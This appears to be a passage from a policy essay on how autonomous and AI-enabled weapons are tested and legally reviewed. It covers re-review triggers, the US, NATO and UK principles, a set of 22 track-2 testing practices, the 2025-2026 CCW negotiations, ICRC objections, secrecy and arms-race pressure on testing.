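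Having a way to recognise the changes the word covers matters more than which word is chosen. Reviewers could record the error rates their approval depends on, and testers could measure those rates again for each new version. If reviewers approved the software on the assumption that it wrongly marks no more than 1 civilian in 100, and a retrained version wrongly marks 3, they should reopen the review no matter how few lines of code have changed.

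The draft rule also has a gap, because it covers only changes to the weapon. Moving the drone from empty trenches to a town doesn't change the weapon, but it could make an attack unlawful. Other provisions of the draft would still restrict the drone's use there, but none would specifically require a new review. Directive 3000.09 is better on this point because it lists changes of environment and mission among the reasons for a new approval.

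The MOD expects that some software-defined or highly automated systems may need updates within minutes or hours, which is too fast for a lawyer to examine each one. A state could approve a class of updates in advance, provided each passes an automated test, and require a full review for any other update. Cyber weapons raise a similar problem, and the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* draws on them for guidance on when to review AI tools that keep learning.

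### Explicit, well-defined uses

A reviewer can't judge a weapon's expected use until somebody defines it. The ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 require AI capabilities to have "explicit, well-defined uses". They also require testing of safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout a system's life.

NATO included nearly the same requirement in its 2021 principles, changing "uses" to "use cases" and mentioning NATO and national certification. The US-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy repeats "explicit, well-defined uses". It adds that states should check that systems which keep learning have not lost critical safety features. The declaration is a political commitment, not a treaty.

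A use can be explicit but still too vague to test, as with "help the targeting staff" or "all lawful uses", the phrase the Pentagon wanted in its contract with Anthropic. A practical check would be to give the definition to two teams of testers and see whether they draw up roughly the same trials. Both teams could design trials from the five lines that described the search for troop carriers, but "all lawful uses" would give them little to work with.

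The definition should also cover the people who use the system. At the 2024 REAIM summit on responsible military AI, states produced a Blueprint for Action that says humans must remain responsible for military AI's use and effects. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024) connects that commitment to testing. If an officer is responsible for an attack, testers need to find out whether an ordinary officer can understand and stop the weapon in the time available.

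### British policy

Britain has taken a similar approach. The MOD's 2022 ethical principles call for continuing checks on the reliability of AI-enabled systems, particularly when they learn or move to new contexts. In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, to help its organisations put the principles into practice.

In its January 2026 approach to testing, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) plans to gather evidence by combining simulation, test ranges and data from exercises and operations, because it considers fully realistic live tests in the UK impractical. According to the MOD, neither live tests nor isolated simulations can usefully represent advanced enemy systems, and UK ranges can't easily reproduce wartime jamming. Many ranges also lack the equipment to capture and share the data that would validate a simulation.

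Operational data would fill some of these gaps, but they arrive too late for the first legal review, which must take place before the weapon enters service. The first approval will therefore rely heavily on simulation, and reviewers should ask how closely anyone has compared the simulator with real events. Operational data are more useful for deciding whether to reopen the review.

### Twenty-two practices from an unofficial dialogue

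The most detailed international proposal for testing military AI is a set of 22 practices. American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed it in December 2024 after nearly two years of discussion, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). They met in a "track 2" dialogue, where participants speak for themselves and not their governments, so they have no power to impose the practices. Earlier meetings included former officials and at least one participant from Russia.

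Agreement between American and Chinese experts suggests that the practices don't obviously favour either side. The agreement doesn't bind either government, and experts may agree more easily when they don't have to pay for the tests.

A longer version, the undated and unsigned *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, explains the same 22 practices in more detail. The first requires test data from conditions "as close as possible" to those expected in deployment, ideally from the real world. The paper acknowledges that such data may be scarce, because militaries have few chances to record enemy targets and adversaries try to prevent it, and it allows synthetic data as a supplement. This is realistic, but "as close as possible" sets no minimum. If the closest available footage shows a summer training area, testers could follow the practice and still learn very little about how the weapon would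 perform in a town in winter. Reviewers could ask for a list of the remaining differences between test and deployment conditions and restrict the weapon's use accordingly.

Another practice in the longer version requires testing each time a system is redeployed to a different operational environment, until it is retired. This would have required testing Maven's detectors before they went from the Middle East to the Philippines. The workload depends on how much testing each move requires. In the earlier example, preparing the troop-carrier software for winter took 209 extra passes just to check errors on friendly vehicles, or more than ten days at 20 passes a day. The practice allows later tests to be narrower than the first, so a unit could begin with a short local check and do the longer trial only if the results looked poor or the possible harm was severe.

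It is also unclear what counts as a different environment. A drone can fly from farmland into a town in a minute, which leaves no time to test it again. The original definition of the drone's use therefore has to specify the environments, so that either testers cover both or the software keeps the drone out of the untested one.

Under the last practice, states should follow the precautionary principle until they have more experience with AI-enabled military systems. When a system's effects are unknown or disputed, they should approach it with "caution, pause, and review". The practice doesn't specify how much experience is enough, and a state that pauses completely won't gain any from its own forces. It also includes no way to weigh the harm a delayed weapon might have prevented, such as the drone attacks the depot turret would have stopped.

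Fielding a weapon gradually is a more workable form of caution. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons*, an article by scholars at Georgetown University and the University of Iowa, recommends starting with limited functions and letting it take on riskier unsupervised tasks as evidence accumulates. An army could first let the attack drone mark people for an operator, then let it attack vehicles in an empty area, and consider using it in a town only after that. Success at the first two stages would not show that the third was safe, so each stage would need its own tests.

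### How the UN talks dealt with testing

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, the treaty's group of experts spent 30 days in formal meetings trying to agree on the elements of a possible international instrument.

Their December 2025 draft called for tests that included "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use in operational environments. The July 2026 draft covered tests in realistic and variable environments, and also required the targeting functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called these requirements essential to meaningful human control.

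Delegates then argued over the details in September. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat. Ukraine wanted simulations to reproduce the actual circumstances of use, and its delegate called predictability and reliability common sense for any responsible user. The UK proposed requiring simulations only "when necessary", because a state could establish performance by other means. That is reasonable if the other means are live trials, but a state could also use the phrase to avoid testing the hard cases.

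The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development. It says states including Russia and the United States weakened the text. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later said the remaining safeguards rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

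A requirement to understand a weapon is weaker than a requirement that it be reliable. Testers who know that a drone strikes the wrong vehicle one time in five understand its effects quite well, but few people would call the drone reliable. The general rules of international humanitarian law would still apply to its use, but without a separate reliability requirement, a state has more freedom to decide how much error those rules permit.

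The experts also chose a definition based on what a weapon can do, and rejected proposals to base it on the weapon's intended purpose. This prevents a state from escaping the rules by calling a weapon defensive. But a test plan still has to consider purpose, because a drone that can attack a tank in a desert may be equally able to attack a tractor in a village.

The CCW's members began their five-yearly review conference in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The CCW works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a majority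 could not impose a treaty.

The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to develop an instrument over the next two years. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible, but the ICRC regretted that there was no immediate mandate to negotiate one. The new talks could restore the requirements on reliability and testing, but the states that opposed those requirements in September can block them again.

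### Whether any test could be enough

Russia argues that existing law covers these weapons, that there is no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, accepted the September text on the understanding that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations. On this view, a state that tests a weapon properly and reviews it honestly has done enough. A single international test would also suit few weapons, since a ship's missile defence and a small attack drone have very different tasks.

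The ICRC supports testing but thinks some weapons should be illegal whatever their test results. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of violating IHL, partly because some soldiers may be wounded or surrendering. It therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning, but it may be carrying schoolchildren by the afternoon, and a camera could recognise the bus both times without detecting the change.

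A defender of autonomous weapons can reply that soldiers make these mistakes too. Russia claims that such weapons could reduce harm in war. If a drone wrongly attacked fewer civilians than frightened soldiers did in the same town, banning it could lead to more deaths. Testers could partly check this claim by giving soldiers and software the same cases in a mock town. Establishing how often soldiers make such mistakes in real fighting would be much harder, because armies rarely have a complete record.

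Better test results would not answer all the ICRC's objections. It also warns that armed groups and criminals could acquire weapons that target people, and that police might use them where human rights law permits force only as a last resort. A test of how a trained army is expected to use a weapon doesn't measure either danger. The disagreement is therefore partly about evidence and partly about whether a review should consider only the buyer's intended use.

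### Secrecy and outside checks

Outsiders find it hard to trust national testing they can't see. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* reports that the United States discloses its process for reviewing weapons but not its reviews of particular ones. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye insisted in September that nothing in the UN report should require states to share source code or training data.

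States have good reasons to hide some results. An enemy that learned of the troop-carrier software's weakness on snow, for example, could exploit it. Testing outdoors can also reveal secrets, and the MOD counts persistent satellite surveillance among the main threats to its trials. But secrecy also protects a state that has tested badly or not at all, because outsiders cannot distinguish it from one that has tested well and kept the results secret.

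The longer version of the 22 practices suggests publishing the standards for legal reviews and the criteria for deciding how rigorous a test must be and how severe an accident is. Outsiders could then criticise a weak method, but they still couldn't tell whether a programme had followed the published method. To let them find out, a state could allow inspectors with security clearance, from its parliament or an ally, to examine the test records and report whether the weapon met the published standard. Allies have a practical interest in inspecting the records because their own aircraft may fly past the weapon.

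### The argument that rivalry shortens testing

States usually have selfish reasons to test weapons, because an unreliable one can kill their own troops or fail in battle. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that those reasons can be weakened by a security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself and its rival feels less safe and arms in response.

AI makes the problem worse. A rival can count tanks from a satellite but can't see which of them run machine-learning software, and any estimate soon goes out of date. Governments may also believe that the side whose weapons react at machine speed will have a decisive advantage. A government that fears being second may then field a weapon early and skip some of the tests. Its rival, which can see the weapon but can't tell that tests were skipped, has a reason to hurry too.

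This argument is mainly theoretical, but officials do reason this way. Hegseth has described military AI as a race, and the MOD expects adversaries to accept greater safety and ethical risks in their testing than Britain will. Neither statement shows how many tests a state has dropped because of a rival. Armies also shorten tests because they are already at war, as in Ukraine, or to save money, so the effect of rivalry is hard to isolate.

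The article recommends that governments stop talking about an AI arms race and publicly commit to careful testing. It cites the Pentagon's adoption of its 2020 principles as one signal of such a commitment. Rivals will presumably also notice that the Pentagon later cut independent testing, which makes the signal less convincing.

States could go further and share methods for limiting where a weapon operates without supervision, or for shutting it down safely when it leaves those limits. The article acknowledges that this could help an adversary build more effective weapons. Showing a rival how to make a drone return home when it loses its link carries much less risk than sharing the images used to train the drone to recognise tanks.
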